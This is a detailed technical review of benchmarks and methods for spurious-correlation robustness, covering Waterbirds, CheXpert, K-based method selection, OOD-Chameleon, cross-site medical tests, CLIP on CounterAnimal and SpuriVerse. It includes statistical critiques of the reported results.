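The size of a subset is weak evidence by itself. If two models have accuracies of 90% and 88% and make different mistakes, removing slightly more than 2% of the images, all of which only the first model gets right, puts the second model ahead on the remaining 98%. In the colored-digits example, the same kind of removal can put the shape model ahead on a subset containing almost 85% of the images from the training distribution.

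Examples that all models classify correctly can also enlarge a subset. They add the same number of correct answers for every model, so the models stay in the same order and the correlation barely changes. In a subset covering 77% of the chest X-rays, the better models may do worse on only a much smaller number of the images.

The correlation persisted in the separate models used for the final test, which is stronger evidence. If OODSelect had only exploited chance errors of the models in the first set, the correlation should have disappeared in the third. On the chest X-rays, the correlation also stayed negative when selection and testing used different families of architectures, although its strength changed. Models with high in-distribution accuracy must therefore share some tendency to fail on the same images.

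That tendency could be reliance on a spurious feature, but wrong labels in the test data would have the same effect. In a task with two classes, a model that reads a mislabeled scan correctly is marked wrong, so better models score lower on such scans. Suppose 3,000 of the selected chest X-rays are mislabeled and all models classify another 27,000 correctly. The correlation over these 30,000 images would be close to −1 without any spurious feature. The sources of the chest X-rays also differ in their annotation guidelines, which could make labels inconsistent in this way even if no annotator made a mistake. The control with the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because weaker models' predictions match the wrong labels on many mislabeled scans and are counted as correct.

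Another experiment offers some evidence that wrong labels are not the general explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which classify images without further training on the dataset, and found positive correlations on the selected subsets, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the subsets consisted largely of mislabeled photographs, better vision-language models should have done worse on them too. This argument is less convincing for medical images, which these models may not classify well. Salaudeen and colleagues also warn against treating the result as proof of robustness, since the models may already have trained on these public datasets.

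The selected images also share recognizable features. In Terra Incognita, OODSelect tended to leave out centered bobcats in daylight and to include partly hidden ones and infrared pictures. Among the chest X-rays, 68% of the selected patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other," compared with 61% of all patients, and the two groups also differed in sex and race. The share of scans without any finding was nearly the same (39% and 38%), so the subset isn't simply one class. These differences help locate the failures but do not identify the feature that caused them. Automatic descriptions were less successful. For VLCS, a collection of ordinary photographs, they included "x-ray or radiographic."

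Another control would be to run OODSelect on held-out data from the training distribution. Teney and colleagues cite Kaplun and colleagues (2022), who found a subset of the CIFAR photo collection on which accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose. If such subsets are as large in distribution as out of distribution, the shift can't be their cause. They could still matter, as the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training data do.

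In the published version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the line can be an artifact of aggregation. The evidence supports this for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but it doesn't support the strongest popular account of the work. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes coauthor Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst model for 6% to 75% of new data. The 6% refers to PACS, where the correlation is −0.30. A correlation that weak explains only 9% of the variation between models, so it is of little use for predicting where the best model ranks.

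### Comparison with ERM failure

ERM failure concerns how much a single model's accuracy differs between groups, while the condition for a well-specified test concerns how accuracy changes as models rely more on the spurious feature. The two agree on Waterbirds, where ERM does much worse on some groups and Teney and colleagues found the trade-off that a well-specified test should produce.

A benchmark can meet the first requirement and fail the second. If some groups are simply harder to classify, every improvement in the model may help all groups, and accuracy on the line will hold. This could be true of Animals vs. Plants and of CheXpert, which has a rare class.

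Conversely, a benchmark can fail the requirement of ERM failure even though it heavily penalizes reliance on the cue. This can happen when the cue misleads the model on every test example, as in the many-to-many version of Spawrious, where the test data swap the backgrounds. If ERM's accuracy were equally low for every combination of breed and background, the spread across test groups would be zero, and the benchmark would fail the requirement. Comparing the test groups with the training groups would correct this.

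The two criteria also need different information. ERM failure requires group labels but only one trained model. Accuracy on the line requires no group labels but many models, and the models have to differ enough in their reliance on the cue. Comparing ERM with a model that never sees the cue tests the condition directly. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* includes this comparison for one version of Colored MNIST:

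| Training images | Grayscale model | ERM on colored digits | Cost of seeing color |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 90.0% | 3 points |

This version penalizes reliance on color at both sizes, but the penalty is more than four times as large with 500 images. With 2,000 images, a mitigation method can hardly gain more than those 3 points, so noise could easily hide differences between methods. Researchers can't run the same comparison on most of DomainBed, where the spurious signals are subtle, spread over many features, and can't be removed the way turning the picture gray removes color.

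## Choosing a method for a new dataset: do benchmark results carry over?

People consult a benchmark because they want to know how a method will do on some other dataset. That makes the benchmark's ranking a prediction, and researchers can check it by choosing a method on some datasets and measuring how it does on another. Bell and colleagues ran such a check on three rules for choosing a method:

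- All benchmarks: take the method with the highest worst-group accuracy averaged over every benchmark. This selects GroupDRO.
- Valid benchmarks: average only over the benchmarks that pass their three requirements. This selects ReSample.
- Closest benchmark: calculate $K$, their statistic for how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task, on the new dataset. Then find the valid benchmark with the nearest $K$ and take the method that won there.

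They treated each dataset in turn as the new one. The table gives worst-group accuracies on the new dataset, and the last column shows the best score any method reached on it in their experiments.

| New dataset | GroupDRO (all benchmarks) | ReSample (valid benchmarks) | Closest benchmark and its winner | Score of that winner | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert, CBLoss | 87.41 | 87.78 |
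| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 73.95 | 75.08 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52 | 90.50 |
| CivilComments | 72.53 | 72.50 | None | – | 72.53 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09 | 71.09 |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | Colored MNIST, LISA | 72.31 | 80.00 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56 | 37.78 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.68 | 86.98 |
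| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++, Focal | 59.25 | – |

CivilComments has no closest benchmark because the only other text dataset, MultiNLI, failed the validity tests.

CheXpert can serve as an example of a new dataset. Its $K$ is 1.35, and the nearest valid benchmark is Citybirds, at 1.32. ReWeight won on Citybirds, so the rule selects ReWeight, which scores 73.95% on CheXpert, 1.1 points below CBLoss, the best method there. But Waterbirds also has a $K$ of 1.32, and LISA won on that benchmark. The choice of ReWeight therefore depended on the third decimal place of $K$, which could easily change if someone retrained the two models used to compute it.

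### How strong is the evidence?

ReSample beats GroupDRO on six of the nine datasets. The closest-benchmark rule gives the best result of the three on five of eight, including a tie on NICO++. Bell and colleagues take both results as support for their recommendations.

With so few datasets, luck could plausibly explain these results. If ReSample and GroupDRO were equally good, ReSample would win on six or more of nine datasets 25% of the time. Compared with ReSample alone, the closest-benchmark rule scores higher on five datasets, lower on two and the same on one. A fair coin would come up heads at least five times in eight tosses 36% of the time. Coming first among three rules is less likely by chance. If each rule were equally likely to come first, a given rule would do so on at least five of eight datasets 9% of the time, and on at least four, the count if the tie is excluded, 26% of the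 time. These figures treat the datasets as independent, but Waterbirds and Citybirds are near copies, and each is the other's closest benchmark.

Most of the gains are under two points, and the largest difference is a loss on MetaShift, where the closest-benchmark rule picks LISA, which scores 7.7 points less than ReSample. Over the eight datasets where all three rules apply, GroupDRO averages 71.5%, the closest-benchmark rule 71.8% and ReSample 72.3%. ReSample has the best average even though another rule comes first more often.

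The failure on MetaShift shows a weakness in the rule, which always returns the closest benchmark even when none is close. MetaShift's $K$ is 0.18. Its closest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a $K$ of 0.80, and NICO++ is almost equally far away on the other side, at −0.47. A maximum distance would have prevented this mistake but might have ruled out a good recommendation, since CelebA is 1.04 away from CheXpert.

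It is also unclear whether the two averages include the dataset under test. They select the same method in every row, so either they include it or leaving it out never changes the winner. If they include it, the test slightly favors them over the closest-benchmark rule.

A more basic reason to hesitate before using $K$ is that calculating it requires group labels for the new dataset and two models trained on it. Someone with those labels could train a few more methods and compare their worst-group accuracy on validation data directly. The rule saves computing time, but its evidence is indirect. Validation groups too small for a reliable comparison are also too small for a reliable $K$.

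### Dollar Street

Dollar Street is the only dataset in the table that Bell and colleagues did not also use as a benchmark. They had a classifier recognize 42 kinds of household object in the photographs, with geographic region as the attribute, because earlier work had found that vision models do much worse on photographs of homes outside the West.

The three rules score 58.65%, 58.81% and 59.25%, in the order Bell and colleagues hoped for, but only 0.6 points separate the first from the last. The winning recommendation, Focal, comes from NICO++, where its win may have depended on a few images. The comparison also leaves out ERM, so it does not show whether any of the three methods improves on ordinary training.

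Dollar Street has a low $K$, which suggests that a spurious correlation is not its main difficulty. Bell and colleagues ask whether methods designed for spurious correlations are useful for reducing the Western bias of vision models. For example, if stoves in one region look unlike any stove in the training data, the model needs to be trained on pictures of those stoves, which a method that makes it ignore the background does not provide.

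### Methods that rarely do badly

Someone who cannot predict which method will work best may prefer one that seldom does much worse than the best. Bell and colleagues compared each method's median worst-group accuracy with the spread of its scores across benchmarks. CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO had high medians and low spreads. All four give rare groups more influence.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the spread of a method's raw scores is a crude measure of how consistently it performs. A method with the best score on every benchmark would still score about 38% on NICO++ and 90% on Citybirds. The gap between a method's score and the best score on each benchmark is more informative. On the eight benchmarks in the table with a known best score, ReSample is at most 2.4 points behind the best method, and GroupDRO is at most 4.5 points behind.

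However, this steadiness only partly holds across experiments. In the original SubpopBench tables, ReSample trailed the best method on Waterbirds by 13.3 points and GroupDRO by 12.4. ReWeight was more consistent, trailing by 4.1 points in the original tables and 0.3 in the rerun. On CelebA and NICO++, it trailed by at most 1.4 points in the original tables, which makes it a reasonable default when group labels are available.

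### Learning which method to use

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, tried to learn the choice from many examples. They trained a small neural network, the selector, to recommend a training method from a description of the dataset, before anyone trains a model on it. The description has these parts:

- the share of training examples whose attribute agrees with the label, which measures the spurious correlation
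- the balance between the two labels
- the balance between the two attributes
- the availability of the spurious feature, meaning how easy it is to detect compared with the label
- the number of training examples and, in simulated data, the number of input features

For Waterbirds, the first three values would be 0.95, 0.77 and 0.74, where 0.5 means no imbalance. To estimate availability in real images, Jiang and Teney pass them through a pretrained network and measure how tightly the resulting features cluster by attribute and by label:

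$$r = \frac{\sum_y l_y}{\sum_a l_a}$$

Here $l_y$ is the average distance of examples from the center of their class, and $l_a$ is the average distance from the center of the group that shares their attribute value. A high $r$ means the attribute forms tighter clusters than the label, so a model can learn the attribute more easily.

To get training data for the selector, they drew 720 small datasets from CelebA, each with 200 to 1,000 training images. The datasets covered four pairs of label and attribute, such as an open mouth and lipstick, and many combinations of imbalance. They ran five methods on each dataset: ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling of rare groups, undersampling of common groups, and logits adjustment, which requires a larger margin for rare groups. They counted a method as suitable if its worst-group error was within 5 points of the lowest. They then trained the selector on 80%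 of the datasets to predict which methods were suitable.

Jiang and Teney then tested it on the remaining CelebA datasets and on others drawn from MetaShift, Colored MNIST and OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in photographs and artwork. The table gives average worst-group errors with a ResNet-18, so lower is better:

| How the method is chosen | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST | OfficeHome |
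|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 53.4 | 43.1 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Overall best on the selector's training data | 51.3 | 42.4 | 25.1 | 18.2 |
| By the selector | 47.7 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 17.9 |
| Best for each dataset, in hindsight | 44.9 | 36.4 | 21.1 | 14.8 |

The selector recommended a suitable method for 75.0% of the CelebA datasets, 80.6% of the MetaShift datasets and 82.7% of the Colored MNIST datasets. A second selector, trained on CivilComments, did so for 79.4% of the text datasets drawn from MultiNLI.

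The selector helps, but only modestly. Always undersampling would have given errors of 49.8% on CelebA and 40.1% on MetaShift, only 2.1 and 1.1 points worse than the selector, although nobody could have been sure of that choice in advance. On OfficeHome, the selector beats the best fixed choice by only 0.3 points. Jiang and Teney set the imbalances in the other three datasets, but OfficeHome's were already in the data, so it may be the closest of the four to a practitioner's situation.

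A decision tree did almost as well as the neural network on CelebA (73.1% against 75.0%), and its rules are easy to read. It selects undersampling for severe shifts when there is enough data, and logits adjustment for large shifts when data is limited. GroupDRO also suits larger datasets with fairly large shifts. The tree selects ERM or oversampling for mild shifts.

### One number or several

OOD-Chameleon treats the strength of the correlation and the availability of the attribute separately, whereas $K$ combines them into one number. It also uses class balance and dataset size. This should help with a dataset like CheXpert, whose high $K$ may come largely from a rare class. OOD-Chameleon also needs no training run on the new dataset.

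Jiang and Teney tested an approach similar to the closest-benchmark rule. When they replaced their neural network with a selector that looks up the most similar datasets in its training data, the share of suitable recommendations on CelebA fell from 75.0% to 38.6%. The resulting worst-group error, 49.3%, was still lower than that of the best fixed choice in the table. But this selector used several descriptors and searched more than 500 past datasets, while Bell and colleagues' rule uses one number and fewer than ten benchmarks.

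OOD-Chameleon covers only five methods, two labels and two attributes, and Jiang and Teney trained every method with the same untuned settings. In most experiments they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. When they trained the whole network, 67.8% of OOD-Chameleon's recommendations on CelebA were suitable. The selector also needs attribute labels, although estimating them by clustering reduced its accuracy on CelebA by only 1.8 points. Jiang and Teney describe testing on real-world data such as WILDS as a crucial next step.

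One reason to run that test comes from numerical optimization, where researchers also train models to choose an algorithm from a description of the problem. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) found that models trained on one benchmark mostly failed to generalize to others. When a single algorithm dominated the training benchmark, the model typically learned to recommend it every time.

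### The same hospitals in different proportions

A small change in a medical dataset can be enough to make a ranking of methods fail. Delzer and Bender used tissue scans from two hospitals in Camelyon17 to build two training sets, each with 800 images, half of which showed cancer. In the symmetric set, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue came from the other. In the asymmetric set, 98% of the cancerous tissue still came from one hospital, but the healthy tissue came equally from both.

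They compared DFR and GroupDRO with three methods based on explanations of a model's decisions. P-ClArC removes the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious cue, and RR-ClArC penalizes sensitivity to that direction. CFKD generates altered images that change the model's answer, and adds those in which an expert sees no change in the true class to the training data. The scores are mean accuracies over the four groups:

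| Method | Symmetric | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.3 | 75.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 | 75.1 |
| CFKD | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| GroupDRO | 72.6 | 81.0 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| DFR | 63.2 | 81.8 |

The ranking of the five methods reverses completely, although the task, the hospitals and the network stay the same. The top three methods in the asymmetric version are less than a point apart, so their order means little. But RR-ClArC and CFKD go from large gains to none. Some of the reversal may be noise, because each method started from a single trained network and the validation sets were tiny.

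Delzer and Bender also used a dataset of ovarian follicles in which the spurious cue, the follicle's size, occurs naturally. CFKD scored highest with 83.9%, followed by DFR with 82.7%. CFKD had some advantage, because a network trained on balanced data served as the expert.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested a different set of methods on chest X-rays, retinal scans and digits. The best models combined group balancing with a penalty that keeps features for the disease separate from features for the spurious attribute. Like Delzer and Bender, they tested on images from the same sources as the training data, so neither study shows how well its methods work at a new hospital.

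### Tests at new sites

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who include several of SubpopBench's creators, ran that kind of test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They compared ERM with five alternatives, including ReSample, GroupDRO and DANN, which trains a network so that its features do not reveal the attribute. The attributes studied were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. The main score was the fairness gap, which for most diagnoses is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that the model misses.

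On the Boston data, GroupDRO and DANN could close the fairness gap with little loss of overall performance. Models that performed better overall in Boston also did so at the other sites, but a smaller fairness gap in Boston did not reliably mean a smaller one elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs and sex and race combined.

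In a separate example, an ERM model trained on the Californian data misclassified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, a difference that the small gap at the first hospital did not predict.

Yang and colleagues then asked which models to choose when only Boston data are available. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patients led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the six methods, DANN had the smallest average gap at new sites. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-117}$ for DANN's advantage over ERM, but the test compares 1,000 resampled averages for each method. Drawing more resamples would lower the p-value without any new data. The 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and attribute behind the averages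 better indicate how much evidence there is.

Other tests across sites disagree about whether special methods help at all. Two that favor them come from papers introducing a new method:

- *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization* (2025) predicted hospital readmissions at institutions unlike those in the training data. The plain baseline had an AUROC of 51.3%, close to chance, against 54.3% for DANN, 58.3% for IRM and 62.1% for the paper's own method.
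- *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) found that IRM and VREx clearly improved on ERM on unseen collections of retinal images, with the paper's own method ahead of both on average.

By contrast, *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a systematic comparison on motion-sensor data, found no training objective that significantly beat ERM overall, and several that did significantly worse in one of its two settings. The results also depended on the architecture: ERM++, the best alternative, gained 2.3 points with one architecture but only 0.8 on average.

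The choice of score also matters at new sites. In *Higher-Order Domain Generalization in Magnetic Resonance-Based Assessment of Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), the method with the highest accuracy on one external group of patients had lower sensitivity, the share of actual cases detected, than other methods.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) argues that no existing method has been shown to improve significantly on ERM, which is hard to reconcile with the readmission results. It focuses instead on predicting how accurate a trained model will be on new data. A hospital could do this by comparing its unlabeled scans with the training data, or by checking how often several trained models agree on those scans. Jiang and Teney object that such estimates rest on assumptions nobody can verify, so a hospital would still need some labeled scans of its own to check the estimates.

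## Newer and larger models: does a benchmark stay valid?

Nearly all the rankings so far come from two networks from the 2010s, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The case for a benchmark's validity also depends on them. In a valid benchmark, ordinary training has to fail on some groups, and whether it does depends on the network as well as the dataset. $K$ also depends on the network, because it compares two trained versions of the same one.

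Suppose that a stronger network typically gave the true label of a worst-group image in Waterbirds a probability of 0.70 after ERM and 0.80 after reweighting. $K$ would fall from 1.32, its value for ResNet-50, to $\ln(0.80/0.70)$, or 0.13, slightly below MetaShift's 0.18. The spurious correlation would hardly affect the stronger network, even though the images were the same. Bell and colleagues urge caution in comparing $K$ between ResNet-50 and BERT, and the same caution should therefore apply to comparisons between two image networks.

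### The same benchmark with other networks

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran ERM, JTT and DFR on three image datasets from 11 sets of pretrained weights, which are the values a network has learned from a large general dataset before it sees the benchmark. They used ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. Two of the ViTs came from CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Here are worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds for six of the 11, with attribute labels available:

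| Network | Pretraining data | ERM | JTT | DFR | DFR's lead over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million labeled photos (ImageNet) | 76.5 | 74.3 | 90.2 | 13.7 |
| ViT | The same 1.2 million | 51.2 | 52.6 | 80.4 | 29.2 |
| ViT | 14 million labeled photos | 69.9 | 73.8 | 87.2 | 17.3 |
| ViT | 3.6 billion Instagram photos with hashtags | 82.7 | 81.2 | 87.5 | 4.8 |
| ViT (CLIP) | 400 million captioned images (OpenAI) | 40.4 | 40.4 | 78.2 | 37.8 |
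| ViT (CLIP) | 2.3 billion captioned images (LAION) | 39.6 | 46.9 | 75.5 | 35.9 |

ERM with the Instagram weights scores 82.7%, higher than the 80.4% DFR scores on the same architecture with ImageNet weights. The choice of weights can therefore matter more than the choice of mitigation method. The weights also affect how well Waterbirds separates the methods, since the three scores span 6.3 points with the Instagram weights and 37.8 points with OpenAI's.

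Yang and colleagues conclude that larger pretraining datasets give better results. The ViTs trained on labels or hashtags fit that conclusion, but the two CLIP networks score lowest under ERM despite their enormous datasets. Poor hyperparameters may be part of the reason, because the published ranges cover ResNets but not ViTs.

More pretraining helped much less on chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the ViT's worst-group accuracy under ERM rose from 40.4% with ImageNet weights to 48.7% with Instagram weights, while DFR reached 72.5% with the Instagram weights. Instagram has many photos of birds and beaches but presumably few X-rays. A benchmark of everyday photos may therefore become too easy for new models while the medical problem it is meant to represent remains hard.

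Waterbirds and NICO++ still disagree when the network changes. When labels are available, DFR is the best of the three methods on Waterbirds with all 11 sets of weights, but on NICO++ it is the worst with eight and tied for worst with two.

For text, the ranking of methods seems to depend on the network. On CivilComments without attribute labels, JTT ranked first of the three methods with BERT (69.6%) but last with RoBERTa (58.0%), which has the same architecture but was pretrained on much more text. But JTT averages only 51.0% with BERT in SubpopBench's main results, so variation between runs could explain the reversal.

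Different models also appear to share many weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much worse each of 89 varied models does on each class when the usual spurious cues are missing. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. A class with a large gap in one model will often have a large gap in another, though about half of the variation remains unexplained.

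### Cues chosen to mislead CLIP

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It compares an image with phrases such as "a photo of a flamingo" and picks the label whose phrase matches best. Because CLIP hasn't been trained on the benchmark's spurious correlation, any reliance on the background comes from its pretraining.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. The standard deviation over the four groups is 11 or 12 points, depending on the formula, close to the 12.65 that Bell and colleagues found for ResNet-50 trained with ERM. Waterbirds therefore still exposes a weakness in this model. In 16 examples from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), adding noise to a spurious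 part of the image lowered a CLIP model's accuracy on individual classes by between 26 and 75 points.

Researchers chose most earlier test sets for their ability to mislead models trained on ImageNet. CLIP did well on these, and many took this as evidence of robustness. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that CLIP had simply learned different cues. They built a dataset called CounterAnimal in four steps:

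1. Collect 300 to 800 recent photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings.
2. Remove photographs that are mislabeled, damaged or unclear.
3. Label the background of each remaining photograph by hand.
4. Run one CLIP model on them, keep the animals for which its accuracy varies by more than 5% between backgrounds, and save the best and the worst background for each.

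The result has 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs on the easy backgrounds and 5,926 on the hard ones. The CLIP model used for selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Other models had trouble with the same backgrounds:

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
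| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (larger) | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, strictly filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |

Larger CLIP models and better-filtered data reduced the drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds, but more data did not necessarily reduce it. OpenAI's larger CLIP and an ImageNet ViT both score about 85% on easy backgrounds, but CLIP loses 15.1 points on the hard ones and the ViT loses 10.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these particular cues.

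That result is partly built into the design, because cues were included only if they misled a CLIP model, whether or not they also misled an ImageNet model. Choosing cues that mislead ImageNet models favors CLIP instead. *From What to How* (2025), whose test images included 50 previously known dataset artifacts, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. Both findings can be true if each kind of model has its own shortcuts.

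Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why CLIP's training does not remove shortcuts. They analyze a linear version of CLIP with one core feature and one spurious feature. The core feature has an average strength of 1 and a variance of $\sigma_c^2$. The spurious feature has an average strength of $\mu_s$ and a variance of $\sigma_s^2$, and it agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training data. When $p$ is close to 1 and the spurious feature is strong enough, the error rate on images where it misleads is, for large training sets, at least

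$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu_s p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu_s p - 1)^2\sigma_s^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$, $\mu_s = 2$ and $p$ near 1, the model gets at least 66% of these images wrong, while a matching bound puts its accuracy at 98% or more when the spurious feature agrees with the label. In a related experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP on objects whose background color usually matched the class. CLIP's own objective was no more robust than ordinary supervised training.

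*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on spurious backgrounds cannot fully explain the drop on CounterAnimal. The photographs differ in other ways too. A vulture in the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while a vulture in a tree is perched and perhaps half hidden, so the perched bird may be harder to recognize on any background. Such differences would help explain why all 15 ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues tested lose between 7.7 and 20.3 points.

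CounterAnimal meets a version of the ERM failure requirement, because unmodified models do clearly worse on one set of backgrounds. It separates models well, but Wang and colleagues did not use it to rank mitigation methods, so its discriminative power for methods is unknown. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image features, uses CounterAnimal's easy photographs for training and validation. Other researchers test fixes for CLIP on different data. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024), for example, uses a dataset of spiders and crabs. CLIP recognized only about 42% of the spiders photographed on a beach, which is worse than guessing between the two animals.

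### Questions for vision-language models

Newer models answer free-form questions about images, so there is no fixed set of labels and no known training correlation. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) has 2,400 multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of cue, including backgrounds, lighting and relative size. It uses images for which a CLIP model ranked the correct class fairly high but outside its top few guesses, on the theory that a spurious cue had misled the model. GPT-4V then named the likely cues, which were used to write the wrong answer choices. In one example, a boot stands beside a bathroom sink, and a model mistakes it for "a container for liquids."

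The benchmark compares 15 models but does not rank mitigation methods. It also lacks matching images without the cue, so it cannot show that ERM fails. A model may choose the wrong answer because the boot is hard to see.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, dealt with this problem by generating such pairs. They started with 11,225 questions, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that a spurious cue seemed to explain, such as calling a sunny scene rainy because it contains an umbrella. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without. The researchers kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

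Ten pictures is a small sample for this test. If a model were right half the time with or without the cue, its accuracy would still drop by at least 30 points in 13% of cases by chance. With three models making independent errors, about a third of useless cues would pass. Under these assumptions, up to 37 of the 124 cues could have passed by chance.

On the 124 original questions, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but they scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the cues, since the original questions were ones that a strong model had already failed. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which tied for last on the original questions, at 15.3%, but came third on the generated pictures with the same cues, at 47.0%. The correlation between these two sets of scores is 0.47 across the 15 models, or 0.69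 without GPT-4o.

Scores on the generated pictures also correlate with scores on ordinary questions (0.79), an example of accuracy on the line. SpuriVerse therefore measures general ability to a large extent, as well as resistance to cues. Much stronger models have since replaced all 15 models tested, so the scores do not show how current models would do.

Unlike MM-SpuBench, SpuriVerse also tests remedies. Yang, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the generated pictures and tested them on cues that were not in the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 41.6% to 80.0% for Llama and from 35.2% to 78.4% for Qwen, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 16.6 and 14.0 points. Adding ordinary questions to the training data roughly halved those losses but reduced the gains on the original questions by 9 to 14 points.

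The researchers infer that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distractions. The models may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every question with a misleading cue but often right in ordinary ones. Testing the fine-tuned models on the pictures without the cue would help distinguish the two explanations. SpuriVerse has discriminative power, since the remedies differ by tens of points, but it may also give high scores to models that overcorrect.

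### The disagreement returns with prompts

A user who cannot retrain a model can still change its instructions. Two common options are to ask for step-by-step reasoning and to warn the model about misleading cues. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) compared these on the task of extracting facts about patients' lives from clinical text. Language models often inferred drug use from a mention of alcohol or smoking. The table sets its results for alcohol, converted from error rates, beside those for the original questions in SpuriVerse. All figures are percentages correct:

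| Test | Model | Plain prompt | Step by step | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpuriVerse | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 25.0 | 41.9 |
| SpuriVerse | Llama-3.2-11B | 35.5 | 33.1 | 50.0 |
| SpuriVerse | Qwen-2.5-7B | 37.9 | 37.9 | 51.6 |
| Clinical text | Llama-70B | 33.8 | 66.2 | 59.3 |

The warning works best on SpuriVerse for all three models, and step-by-step reasoning works best on the clinical text. The models and the wording of the warnings differ between the two tests, so the kind of task may not be the only cause. But a practitioner would choose a different prompt depending on which test they consulted, just as with Waterbirds and NICO++.

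The clinical test loosely meets both requirements because the unmodified model fails badly when the cue is present and the remedies get different scores. However, it covers only a few cues that the researchers already suspected. *UNMASK* (2026) addresses the earlier task of finding shortcuts in text classifiers and verifying them causally.

### Why new methods still use old benchmarks

Many researchers who propose mitigation methods have not moved to the newer benchmarks. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a method that sorts training images into an "easy" and a "hard" branch, according to whether the network classifies them correctly, and gives each branch its own classifier. The paper tests the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, a skin-lesion dataset and two versions of MNIST, using ResNet-50 and LeNet-5, a small network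 from 1998.

This choice makes sense because the datasets are small enough for repeated runs and their groups are known. Garg and colleagues, for example, could check that 82.2% of landbirds on water ended up in the hard branch for landbirds. Nobody could make the same check on the billions of images used to train a modern model, because nobody has labeled the cues in them. Wang and colleagues also point out that some older test sets are in CLIP's training data, so CLIP might score well because it was trained on those images.

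Comparability with earlier work is not a strong reason to keep using ResNet-50. Garg and colleagues copied all eight competing scores on Waterbirds from earlier papers. Their figure for ERM is 63.3%, while other studies of ResNet-50 report 60.0%, 69.1% and 73.8%. A new method's margin over ERM can therefore change by more than 10 points depending on which of these figures it is compared with.

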